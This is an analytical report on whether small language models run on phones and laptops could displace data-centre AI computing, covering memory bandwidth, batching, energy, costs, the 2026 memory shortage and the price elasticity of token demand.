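An agent makes many separate calls to a language model during one job, and most of those calls may be simple. This is a stronger argument for small models than Klement's, because a small model would only have to be good enough for the common steps, rather than match a frontier model at whole jobs.

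In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Nvidia researchers argue that a small model trained for the task should be enough for a typical call from an AI agent. Such a call might ask the model to interpret a command, fill in a template or write a request to another program in a fixed format. The agent's instructions already confine a large model to a narrow part of what it can do. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, had already beaten GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using software tools.

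They also describe how a company could make the change. It records the agent's calls, removes confidential material and groups similar calls together. It then trains a small model for each group, and 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. The large model still handles open-ended planning and conversation. As the agent works, it produces new examples that the company can use to retrain the small models.

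For three open-source agents, the researchers estimated how many of the calls small models could take over:

| Agent | What it does | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates the staff of a software company | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% |

These are judgements about what each agent uses its model for. The researchers didn't switch any calls to a small model and measure the results, and small losses of reliability could add up. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a large model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. A small model then replaces it on 12 of those steps and gets each right 99% of the time. If any error ruins the job, the success rate falls from 98% to 88%. Training the small model on those specific steps might close the gap, but a company would have to test that.

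Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) go further in their position paper, *Beyond Scaling: Agents Are Heading to the Edge*, and argue that personal agents should run on the user's device ("the edge"). They believe small models are already good enough for most of such an agent's work, which they take to be scheduling, summarising and operating other software. One of their examples is WideSeek-R1-4B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on tests of finding information, with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

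They prefer the device mainly because the data the agent needs is there. Files, sensor readings and the state of open programs change constantly, and a cloud agent works from a copy that may be out of date. If someone moves a meeting a few seconds before the agent replies to an invitation, the copy may still show the old time.

They also point to network delay. At 200 to 500 milliseconds per step, it adds 10 to 50 seconds to a task with 50 to 100 steps. Running the model on the device avoids this delay, but it saves time overall only if the device is fast enough. In the Stanford agent test, MiniMax-M2.5 took about 22 seconds per terminal task on the Mac and 2 seconds on the server, so slower processing can easily add more time than the network does, though a smaller model would narrow the difference.

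Tian and colleagues concede that the typical agent request in 2026 still goes to the cloud. They give three reasons. First, AI companies earn money from cloud tokens but not from work done on a customer's device. Second, only Apple, Google and Microsoft can build an agent into the operating systems that most people use, and they take years to make such changes. Third, the software that should catch a small model's mistakes isn't reliable enough yet. Small models need it because they tend to get stuck when given loose instructions or a bad plan, while large models can often recover.

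Tian and colleagues accept that the cloud remains defensible for frontier-scale tasks if a few such tasks turn out to provide most of the value of agents. The most common steps may not be the ones that customers pay most for. The Nvidia researchers leave open whether large shared models will stay cheaper because data centres can keep them in steady use.

### Who has moved

Companies are moving away from the most expensive models. *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post that sides with Klement, collects press reports of the change. It quotes the Financial Times journalist Toby Nangle, according to whom closed models handled three fifths of OpenRouter's queries at the start of 2026 and a quarter by September. Nangle names DoorDash, Siemens, Airbnb, AT&T and the law firm Latham & Watkins among the organisations moving to open-weight models. Some London asset managers are reluctant to send confidential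 data to the owners of closed models.

Almost none of this shows work leaving data centres. Nangle notes that large open-weight models use data-centre capacity just as closed ones do. He sees these open models as more of a problem for Anthropic and OpenAI than for data-centre owners.

Thomson Reuters is the most detailed case. It spent about $40 million over two years on its own language model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, to rely less on suppliers including Anthropic. The final training run cost about $450,000. This is lost business for the AI laboratories. But "in-house" can mean only that the company controls the model, wherever it runs, and the reports quoted in *Small Is Beautiful* don't state that this one runs on employees' computers.

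Products that run models locally are easier to find than figures on how much they are used. Perplexity, an AI search company, has launched an agent called Portable Computer that runs on Nvidia's $5,200 DGX Spark or on Linux machines with Nvidia graphics cards. Each task starts on the device, and the software asks permission before it sends a step to the cloud. Perplexity's Mac version uses cloud models for research and reasoning, and a local Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for private files and apps. This is closer to the mixture that Mitchell expected than to an exit from the cloud.

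Some people have moved completely from cloud models to local ones. In *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) describes using two mini PCs to process millions of tokens a day and avoid cloud fees. His case shows that a determined user can switch, but it doesn't show how many users will.

Local use is hard to count because neither OpenRouter nor any other cloud service records requests processed on a laptop. The lack of figures is therefore weak evidence that few people have moved to local models. Better evidence would come from a large employer that reported both a smaller cloud bill and the number of tokens its own machines had processed. Perplexity could also publish the share of Portable Computer's steps that users allow to leave the device.

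## The cost of an answer on a device and in a data centre

A user can run a small model on their own machine or rent it from a company that runs it in a data centre. The answers will be much the same, but the speed, energy use and price will differ. These differences come mostly from how fast each machine can read its memory and how many people share the machine.

### Why memory sets the speed

To write one token, a processor reads every active parameter from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each. At four bits per parameter, it does about four operations per byte read. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), an ordinary desktop processor can do about a trillion operations a second but read only about 50 gigabytes, which is enough time for about 20 operations per byte. It therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory.

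Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to calculate a ceiling on the speed at which one user can receive text:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 30 billion parameters at four bits each, the processor has to read 15 gigabytes per token. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that uses 3 billion parameters per token requires reading only 1.5 gigabytes, so its maximum speed at the same memory bandwidth is ten times as high. The table combines bandwidths from Saad-Falcon and colleagues with newer ones from Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications.

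| Hardware | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Dense, tokens per second | Mixture of experts, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desktop processor | 50 | 3 | 33 |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 | 36 | 364 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 1,200 | 80 | 800 |
| Nvidia B200 (data centre) | 8,000 | 533 | 5,333 |

The M4 Max generates 36 tokens a second, or about 27 words, which is far more than anyone can read in that time, so a good desktop is fast enough for ordinary chat. It is less suited to a model that reasons at length, because 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly five minutes on the M4 Max, compared with 19 seconds on the B200.

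Neither model fits on an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes of memory. A 4-billion-parameter model needs 2 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and the phone's memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes a second would allow up to 30 tokens a second. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests of such a model, the phone took 10.5 times as long per question as the M4 Max, which is close to the ninefold difference in their bandwidth.

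Real speeds fall below these ceilings, and the gap is widest on the fastest hardware. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model writing for one user. Nvidia's L4, a card with fairly slow memory, reached 81% of its ceiling, but the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast. This is partly because a computer needs time to start each of the many small operations that produce a token, and this startup time is a larger share of the total on a fast processor. If the B200 also reached 27%, it would write about 144 tokens a second for a single user, and its lead over a desktop would be much smaller than in the table.

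The choice of software also matters on slower hardware. On the L4, the best four-bit software cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to 17, while another four-bit program cut it only to 59. Someone who shrinks a model to fit a home machine may therefore save memory but gain little speed.

When a model reads a request, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed, because all the words are available at once and the processor can use each parameter on many tokens after reading it once. Apple's comparison of laptops with its M5 and M4 chips on several small models, reported in Particle.news' *Apple's MLX Taps M5 Neural Accelerators for Up to 4x Faster Local LLMs*, shows both limits. The M5 has new circuits for arithmetic, and it cut the wait for the first token by up to a factor of four. It wrote the following tokens only 19–27% faster, in line with its 28% higher memory bandwidth.

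The high ceiling for mixture-of-experts models also depends on the whole model fitting in memory. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) describes a machine running a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. The model took up 134 gigabytes, too much for the machine's memory, so the machine fetched parameters from disk as needed. It wrote 0.44 tokens a second, about one word every three seconds. A usable 10 tokens a second would have required a disk 50 times as fast.

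### How a data centre shares each reading

Suppose 64 people are using the same 15-gigabyte model on one B200. With batching, the server answers them together:

1. It takes the latest token from each of the 64 conversations.
2. It reads the first layer of the model's parameters from memory and applies them to all 64 tokens.
3. It does the same with each later layer, until it has one new token for every conversation.
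4. It sends out the tokens, replaces any finished conversations with waiting ones, and starts again.

The B200 takes about 1.9 milliseconds to read 15 gigabytes, whether it is serving one person or 64. Serving 64 raises its maximum total output from 533 tokens a second to about 34,000, and each person's text arrives almost as fast as it would for a single user.

This works until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Galanti and colleagues give the batch size at which that happens:

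Batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second / (2 × memory bandwidth)

The result is about 290 on a B200 for parameters stored in 16 bits. At four bits, each parameter takes a quarter as long to read, so the result would be about 72 if the processor did arithmetic at the same speed.

Long conversations lower the practical limit on batching. A model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token it has processed and reads them again at each step. Each conversation has its own cache, so the processor must read a separate one for every conversation in the batch. By Chen's figures, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model stores about 1.07 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. With 64 such conversations, the processor would have to read 69 gigabytes of stored results at each step, nearly five times the size of the model.

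Customers' patience also limits batch size, because very large batches make everyone wait longer for each token. Batching can still increase output a lot. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an older Nvidia processor, the A100, can generate at most about 145 tokens a second for one user of a 7-billion-parameter model, while its arithmetic circuits could handle roughly 10,000.

A model can't generate the words of a single reply as a batch, because it has to choose each word before it can work out the next. It must therefore read all its active parameters again for every word. Someone using a laptop alone can fill some of the spare capacity by generating several attempts at once, as Galanti and colleagues did with programming problems, or by running several agents. But a personal machine usually has one request to answer or none.

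### Energy per answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how many correct answers different processors produced per joule of energy (one watt for one second). Running the same models with one request at a time, a B200 produced 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as an M4 Max. Processing requests in batches of 64 raised the B200's figure by a factor of 11 to 20. With Qwen3-8B, the energy per answer fell from 6,449 joules to 548, because the processor drew only about three and a half times as much power while handling 64 requests at once.

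Together, the two results make the batched B200 about 28 times as efficient as the Mac on Qwen3-8B, which is probably too high. Dividing the Mac's accuracy on this model by its accuracy per watt implies that it drew about 350 watts. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists a maximum of 145 watts for a whole M4 Max machine and 270 watts for the much larger M3 Ultra. The researchers' Mac had more memory than the M4 Max machine Apple lists and may have drawn somewhat more power, but it is unlikely to have drawn twice as much.

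If the Mac had drawn 145 watts for the same length of time, it would have been as efficient as the B200 on single requests. The B200 would still have been about 11 times as efficient with batching. The B200's figures also overstate its efficiency because they leave out the energy used by the rest of the server and the cooling. The advantage of batching looks secure, but the evidence that data-centre chips are more efficient without it is weak.

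Phones do well on energy. At four bits, an iPhone 16 Pro used about 350 joules per question with Qwen3-4B and gave twice as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max, though the Mac's power draw may be overstated too. Battery life is a tighter constraint. About 140 such questions would drain a full battery, assuming a typical capacity of 14 watt-hours. The chip also runs near its peak power for more than half a minute per question, and a phone has no fan to remove the heat.

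These differences are worth very little money to a person deciding where to run a model. At an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the Mac's answer costs less than a tenth of a cent, even on the study's high figure. An elevenfold saving does matter to a company that answers billions of requests.

### The case for a machine that is already there

Supporters of local AI can reply that comparing processors is irrelevant because millions of people already own a capable computer that sits idle most of the day. They bought it for other reasons, so the only extra cost of using it for AI is electricity. Their files never leave the machine, and they pay no subscription. The model works without a network connection, and no provider can withdraw it or raise its price.

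The strength of this argument depends on whether the machine was bought for something else. The cheapest Mac Studio with the newer M5 Max chip costs $2,499, according to Stout's *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra*. It has 36 gigabytes of memory and reads from it at 460 gigabytes a second. Qwen3-32B, a dense model, takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits, so the machine can generate at most 29 tokens a second with it.

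A realistic speed is about 20 tokens a second, or 70% of the ceiling. This assumption is based on other hardware. The L4 in Chen's tests slightly exceeded 70%, while *LazyWeights* (2026) reports 40–64% on a small Nvidia board. The calculation also assumes that the machine lasts four years, draws 145 watts while generating text (Apple's maximum for the previous model) and uses electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

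It would write 50 million tokens in four years if it ran 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day, and 1.26 billion if it ran half the time. The second column shows a mixture-of-experts model that writes 100 tokens a second, about a third of the maximum speed for a model with 3 billion active parameters.

| Cost per million tokens written | Dense, 20 tokens a second | Mixture of experts, 100 tokens a second |
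|---|---|---|
| Machine bought for AI, 2% use | $49.90 | $9.98 |
| Machine bought for AI, 50% use | $2.38 | $0.48 |
| Machine already owned, electricity only | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Hosted price, August 2025 | $0.45 | $0.14 |

The hosted prices come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who took them from OpenRouter for Qwen3-32B and for GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model of roughly similar size. They are 16 months old. Competition may have lowered them since then, and more expensive memory may have raised them. Hosts also charge for reading the request, at 10 cents per million tokens for Qwen3-32B, and a local machine needs time and power to read it too.

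Buying a computer just to save money on the dense model makes no financial sense at these prices. A cloud company would charge about $23 for all the tokens that the $2,499 computer generates in four years at 2% use. Even if it ran day and night, the computer would cost $1.39 per million tokens, three times the cloud price. The cloud company's hardware is far more expensive, but batching spreads its cost over many customers.

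For someone who already owns the machine, the electricity to run the dense model costs about as much as renting the model. Running it at home is cheaper only if electricity costs less than about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. The mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run at home than to rent because it generates five times as many tokens as the dense model for the same power, but someone who uses it for half an hour a day would save only about $4 a year.

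The savings are larger for people who now pay for a subscription or a top model. A subscription at $20 a month, for example, costs $960 over four years, while the electricity for 50 million tokens from the dense model costs about $20. Companies that pay around $4 per million tokens for a top model could also save by buying machines and using them half the time, if the small model is good enough, though they could save more by renting the same small model.

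### The memory shortage

A computer that someone already owns can run a model only if it has enough free memory. A 15-gigabyte model won't run well on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, because the operating system and other programs need several gigabytes. Most people would therefore have to buy more memory than they otherwise need, and memory became much more expensive in 2026.

Data centres are the main cause. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now account for about half the available capacity for making memory and storage chips, as reported by Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Its forecasts for the two kinds of device are:

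| | Phones | PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in shipments, 2026 | −14% | −13.9% |
| Change in shipments, 2027 | −12.6% | −11.2% |
| Shipments in 2027 | 953 million | 227 million |
| Change in average price, 2027 | +16.5% | +15.7% |

IDC also expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and to reach $682 in 2027. It would be the first year since 2012 with fewer than a billion phones shipped, and PC shipments would be the lowest since 2005. If people keep their old computers longer, machines that can run a good small model will spread more slowly than we would expect from improvements in the models alone.

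IDC expects the sharpest fall in shipments among cheap phones, which matter less for local AI because few of them could run a useful language model. It forecasts 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. Some capable computers are also still affordable, since holiday deals include laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500.

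The shortage has most affected computers with the most memory, which enthusiasts use to run large open-weight models. In 2025 a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256-gigabyte one by May. It now sells a newer 512-gigabyte Mac Studio for $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The price of upgrading from 96 gigabytes to 512 rose from $9.62 to $37.26 per added gigabyte. At those rates, the memory needed to hold a 15-gigabyte language model rose from $144 to $559.

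Some open-weight models don't fit even in 512 gigabytes of memory. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 493 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The model and its working memory don't fit on one machine, so a user needs two of the $22,299 computers or four with 256 gigabytes each.

Data centres pay more for memory too, but they need much less of it per user, so scarce memory favours sharing a model on a server. If 64 people each run a 15-gigabyte model at home, they need 960 gigabytes in total to store it. A server needs only one copy, plus the stored results for each conversation. With the Mistral figures, those results would take up 69 gigabytes for 64 fairly long conversations, bringing the total to 84 gigabytes.

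IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028 and thinks new capacity will go to AI and servers first. Other industry reports put the end of the shortage in 2029 or 2030. A sharp fall in data-centre building would probably end it sooner, which would make local AI cheaper at the same time as data-centre computing became easier to rent.

### Which work is cheaper at home

A small model is cheaper to run locally when its user already owns a machine with enough spare memory, the model uses few parameters per token and the work comes in short bursts. Summarising private documents on a good office computer meets these conditions. Some users will run a model locally even when it costs more, such as a law firm that can't send client files to outsiders or an engineer working without an internet connection.

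Long agent jobs are poorly suited to devices. At 20 tokens a second, a job that writes a million tokens takes almost 14 hours, and the delay far outweighs the savings in fees. A faster mixture-of-experts model would still need nearly three hours. Phones suit brief, simple requests, and anything longer will usually belong in a data centre because it would drain the battery and heat up the phone.

Instead of using laptops or the cloud, companies can also run a model on a shared computer in the office. If 20 employees share it, the computer can batch their requests and stay busy for more of the day, which lowers the cost of each answer. The data also stay in the building. This would take business from the cloud companies, but it lowers costs in the same way a data centre does, and the computer is still idle at night.

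## Whether cheaper AI reduces or increases demand for data centres

Even if small models take over a lot of work, data centres will stay full as long as total use of AI grows fast enough. People who favour continued building expect this growth because each fall in price makes more uses worth paying for. They often cite the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI tokens, recounts his argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so led people to use more of it.

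### How use responds to price

When a fall in cost leads people to use more of something, economists call the increase "rebound". Whether it outweighs the saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the standard rule that a fall in price increases total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1.

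For a large price fall the effect compounds. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, and the price falls by a factor of *k*:

Use is multiplied by *k*ᵉ

Spending is multiplied by *k*ᵉ⁻¹

A fivefold price fall then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 45% of the old level |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 72% |
| 1.0 | 5 times | 100% |
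| 1.1 | 5.9 times | 117% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224% |

Demand for computing also depends on why the price fell. If customers switch to a model that does a fifth of the computing for each token, demand for computing follows the spending column and, at an elasticity of 0.5, falls by more than half. If the seller has only cut its profit margin, each token takes as much computing as before, so demand follows the tokens column and more than doubles, although the price war could ruin the companies that rent the data centres.

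### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, provide the most careful estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI tokens, 1.11. They used OpenRouter's records of open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. Better models cost more and attract more use, which can hide the effect of price, so they compared hosts of the same model on the same day.

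Statistical uncertainty alone puts the estimate anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. After a fivefold price fall, spending would drop 40% at the low end of that range and rise 140% at the high end. The estimate is also too high for the market as a whole, because it counts a customer's move to a cheaper host as a full response to price, even though the customer uses no more AI. Some of those moves may not be the customer's decision, since OpenRouter's software can choose the host. Demirer and colleagues conclude that rebound is unlikely to exceed the saving in the short run. They leave the long run open, because companies take time to decide what to use AI for.

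*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, estimates an elasticity of almost exactly one, but it also uses OpenRouter data, so it is not independent support. Ordinary cloud computing has a longer record. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three estimates: 1.2 for Amazon's young cloud business in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 for various types of rented machine in a later study, and about 0.5 in another. Perhaps demand becomes less sensitive to price as a market matures, but the studies differ too much in method to establish that.

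OpenAI discounted two of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, from 27 July to 14 August 2026, which came close to being an experiment in how price affects demand. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of the undiscounted Sol rose only 1.1-fold. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) gives list-price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. If the discounts were the same size, the price elasticity of demand would be 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra.

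A figure like 7.7 can't be applied to AI use in general, because most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other laboratories' models, so much of the rise was existing use moving between laboratories. Use after the promotion is more encouraging for data-centre builders. Nearly a third of the users who had tried a discounted model during the promotion kept using one, and total daily use was higher afterwards than during it, although OpenRouter attributes most of the increase to a few very large users.

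Spending figures for the whole market suggest a much stronger response to price than these estimates do, but they mix the effect of price with everything else that changed. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that token volume on Vercel's gateway rose 59% in July 2026 and spending rose 37%, which means the average token price fell by about 14%. If the lower price caused all the growth in volume, the elasticity would be about 3. It is much more likely that new customers arrived and existing ones found more for agents to do, and that both would have happened at the old price. At Anthropic, too, other changes affected revenue more than price did. The company estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, but revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

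Customers can also spend the savings on higher quality, which a price elasticity for a fixed model can't capture. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 because they moved to better models.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that demand for AI will be elastic because cheap computing makes new applications possible. That is a reasonable guess about the long run, but no study has measured it. Short-run evidence suggests that lower prices alone would leave spending about level or reduce it. The case for building data centres depends on demand growing for other reasons, mainly that models can do more.

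### Requests and computing

Claims about how much work small models can take over are usually based on the number of requests, but some requests need far more computing than others. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests are chats that use one unit of computing each, and the other 20 are agent runs that use 50 units each. The chats use 80 units in total and the agent runs use 1,000. If every chat moved to a phone or laptop, data centres would lose 80% of their requests but only about 7% of their computing load.

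The figure of 50 is an assumption, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides a basis for a firmer one. The study estimates how fast the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell processors at the end of 2025 could serve Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for requests of three lengths, each with a 1,000-token reply.

| Type of request | Tokens read | Tokens written per second, worldwide | Capacity per request |
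|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 20 billion | 1 |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.3 |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 500 million | 40 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. The figures are for single calls to the model, and an agent makes many. Fifty typical coding calls would take about 167 times the capacity of one ordinary request, and moving all the chats would then remove only 2% of the load. The true ratio could be lower, because the calculation ignores an agent's ability to reuse stored results from its earlier calls. It could also be higher, because Epoch AI based the ordinary request on OpenRouter's average, which includes programming, and a question typed into a chatbot is usually much shorter.

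Company figures also suggest a large gap. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day. Someone who sends a chatbot ten ordinary requests a day uses about 90,000 tokens daily, so the average Meta employee used about 260 times as many. In a research project at Anthropic, about 950 agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, about as many as 23,000 ordinary requests would use.

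Revenue is concentrated in a similar way. Sacra reports that 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 each provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. The other 40 million or so provided 26%, or about $230 each. If half of the small customers' spending moved to local models, Anthropic would lose 13% of its revenue. But large customers could also move, because they have the engineers and the motive to run their own models, as Thomson Reuters has done. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

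The example also assumes that all of the agents' computing stays in data centres. The Nvidia researchers thought that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three agents. If 60% of the agents' computing left along with all the chats, the load would fall by 63% instead of 7%. Most laptops are too slow for long agent jobs, so in the next few years those calls are more likely to move to small models in the same data centres, which would keep the customers but do less computing for them. Agents switching to smaller models are therefore a bigger risk to a builder than chats moving to phones.

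### Training, research and serving customers

Laboratories use central computing mainly to train models, run research experiments and serve customers. Small models on users' machines can replace only the serving.

The latest breakdown of a leading laboratory's computing costs is for 2025. Epoch AI, drawing on reports in The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research and $2.7 billion on computing for serving customers, or 60% and 40%. The second figure is inferred from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. On these numbers, if half of all serving moved to devices, Anthropic would need a fifth less computing. Serving accounts for an even smaller share at two Chinese laboratories. According to Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, research took about 78% of computing costs at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

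Anthropic's accounts for 2026 give only a total for computing and infrastructure, but they suggest that serving's share has grown from 40%. In the third quarter, the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $17 billion. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, serving alone would have cost $10.2 billion, so it must have become cheaper. But its cost would have had to fall to 23 cents per dollar of revenue for its share to stay at 40%. The actual figure is probably between 23 and 60 cents, which would mean that more than 40% of Anthropic's computing is exposed to competition from small models.

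Research may keep data centres busy even if customers leave. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, and it uses processors inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it achieves 5% to 20% of a processor's peak speed, against 15% to 35% for ordinary training, so the same number of calculations takes roughly twice as many processor-hours. Research staff are also using agents heavily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year.

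But laboratories have to fund research with money from customers or from investors who expect customers later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If small models took a large share of the revenue from serving models, research budgets would probably fall too after a year or two, even if no research computing moved to laptops.

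Small models create some demand for central computing, because developers need large models to help train them and to generate their training text. This demand is tiny. At Epoch AI's figure of 20 billion tokens a second, the world's Blackwell processors could generate 15 trillion tokens, a very large training set, in about 13 minutes. If the developer discarded nine tenths of the text as faulty, generating enough usable text would take about two hours.

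Training a frontier model as the teacher costs far more than training a small student model, but one teacher can serve any number of students, and its owner would have trained it anyway. Data-centre builders therefore can't count on the production of small models to fill many buildings.

### Whether computing was scarce in 2026

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla concluded that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. The article belongs to a series that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as informal and opinionated.

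Their supply figures cover about 3.4 million Blackwell processors, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They calculated how quickly each rack of 72 could move data and do arithmetic while giving every user at least 35 tokens a second. Checking the results against 111 real test runs lowered the estimate for a typical rack by more than a third.

The demand estimate is much rougher. There are about 30 million software engineers, and roughly 47% of them used AI daily in mid-2025. If all these daily users used it as intensively as Meta's staff, they would need about 200 million written tokens a second. If each spent $300 a day, the most that Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need about 4 billion a second at Kimi's prices. The tenfold growth rate is based instead on the total tokens that Google and the industry as a whole report processing.

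With growth of 10-fold and 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 a year. When it overtakes supply depends on which of the starting figures one believes:

| Supply, tokens per second | Demand, tokens per second | Time until demand exceeds supply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (ordinary requests) | 200 million | 4.3 years |
| 20 billion (ordinary requests) | 4 billion | 1.5 years |
| 6 billion (typical coding) | 4 billion | 4 to 5 months |
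| 500 million (long sessions) | 200 million | 10 months |
| 500 million (long sessions) | 4 billion | Already eight times too high |

The estimate is compatible with either a severe shortage or years of spare capacity. Emberson and Sevilla themselves calculate that the Blackwell processors could have served every token then processed worldwide, about 5 billion a second, if the requests were short or medium-length.

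Their growth rates also measure different things. The supply rate assumes a fixed model, while the tokens that Google and others count come from an unknown and changing mix of models. If the average token needed a third as much computing after a year, a tenfold rise in tokens would require only 3.3 times as much computing, and supply would keep up. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge the problem but still think a shortage is likely, in which everyday users would move to smaller models and the largest would be reserved for work such as coding.

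Supply has since grown faster than they assumed for the work that matters most, which is running agents. *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, because newer processors have more and faster memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. There are only about 30 million software engineers, so a mass move to efficient models would leave much of that memory idle unless agents spread far beyond programming.

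#### Signs of shortage

Buyers of computing found it scarce in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that use was growing faster than costs were falling, and that even record spending was not buying enough capacity to meet demand. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than the $8.9 billion that *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports for the whole first half of the year. Its annual computing costs have grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when they were $433 million. Revenue from customers has also grown, with OpenAI's annualised revenue rising from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

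Spending overstates the growth in computing, however, when each unit costs more. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing bought at higher prices. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Higher prices benefit data-centre owners, but they also give tenants a reason to look for smaller models.

#### Signs of plenty

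Token prices, by contrast, generally fell. AIMultiple, a research firm that tracks them, found that GPT-6 Sol launched in September at $4.00 per million tokens, 64% below GPT-5.6 Sol's price in July. GPT-6 Luna launched at 20 cents, against $2.25 for its predecessor. But Google's Flash models launched in 2026 at $3.00 or more, compared with a median launch price of 85 cents for small closed models in 2025.

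If computing were scarce, one might expect tokens to become more expensive, as Emberson and Sevilla did for large models. Greater efficiency can explain some of why OpenAI instead cut its price by 80%. OpenAI reports that improvements to its low-level software cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% and that other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Those gains are much too small to account for the whole price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings, accepted a lower margin or both. OpenAI also says it still needs more computing, but it has an interest in saying so because it is trying to finance that computing.

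The price of renting a processor is a better sign of scarcity than the price of a token, since model improvements alone don't lower rental prices. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing in the same quarter that OpenAI cut its token prices. This fits a shortage of processors and fierce competition among the companies that rent them, not a glut.

Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) claims that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the two years before. At that rate, a model would be only 28% larger after five years. The claim is hard to check because the leading laboratories keep their models' sizes secret.

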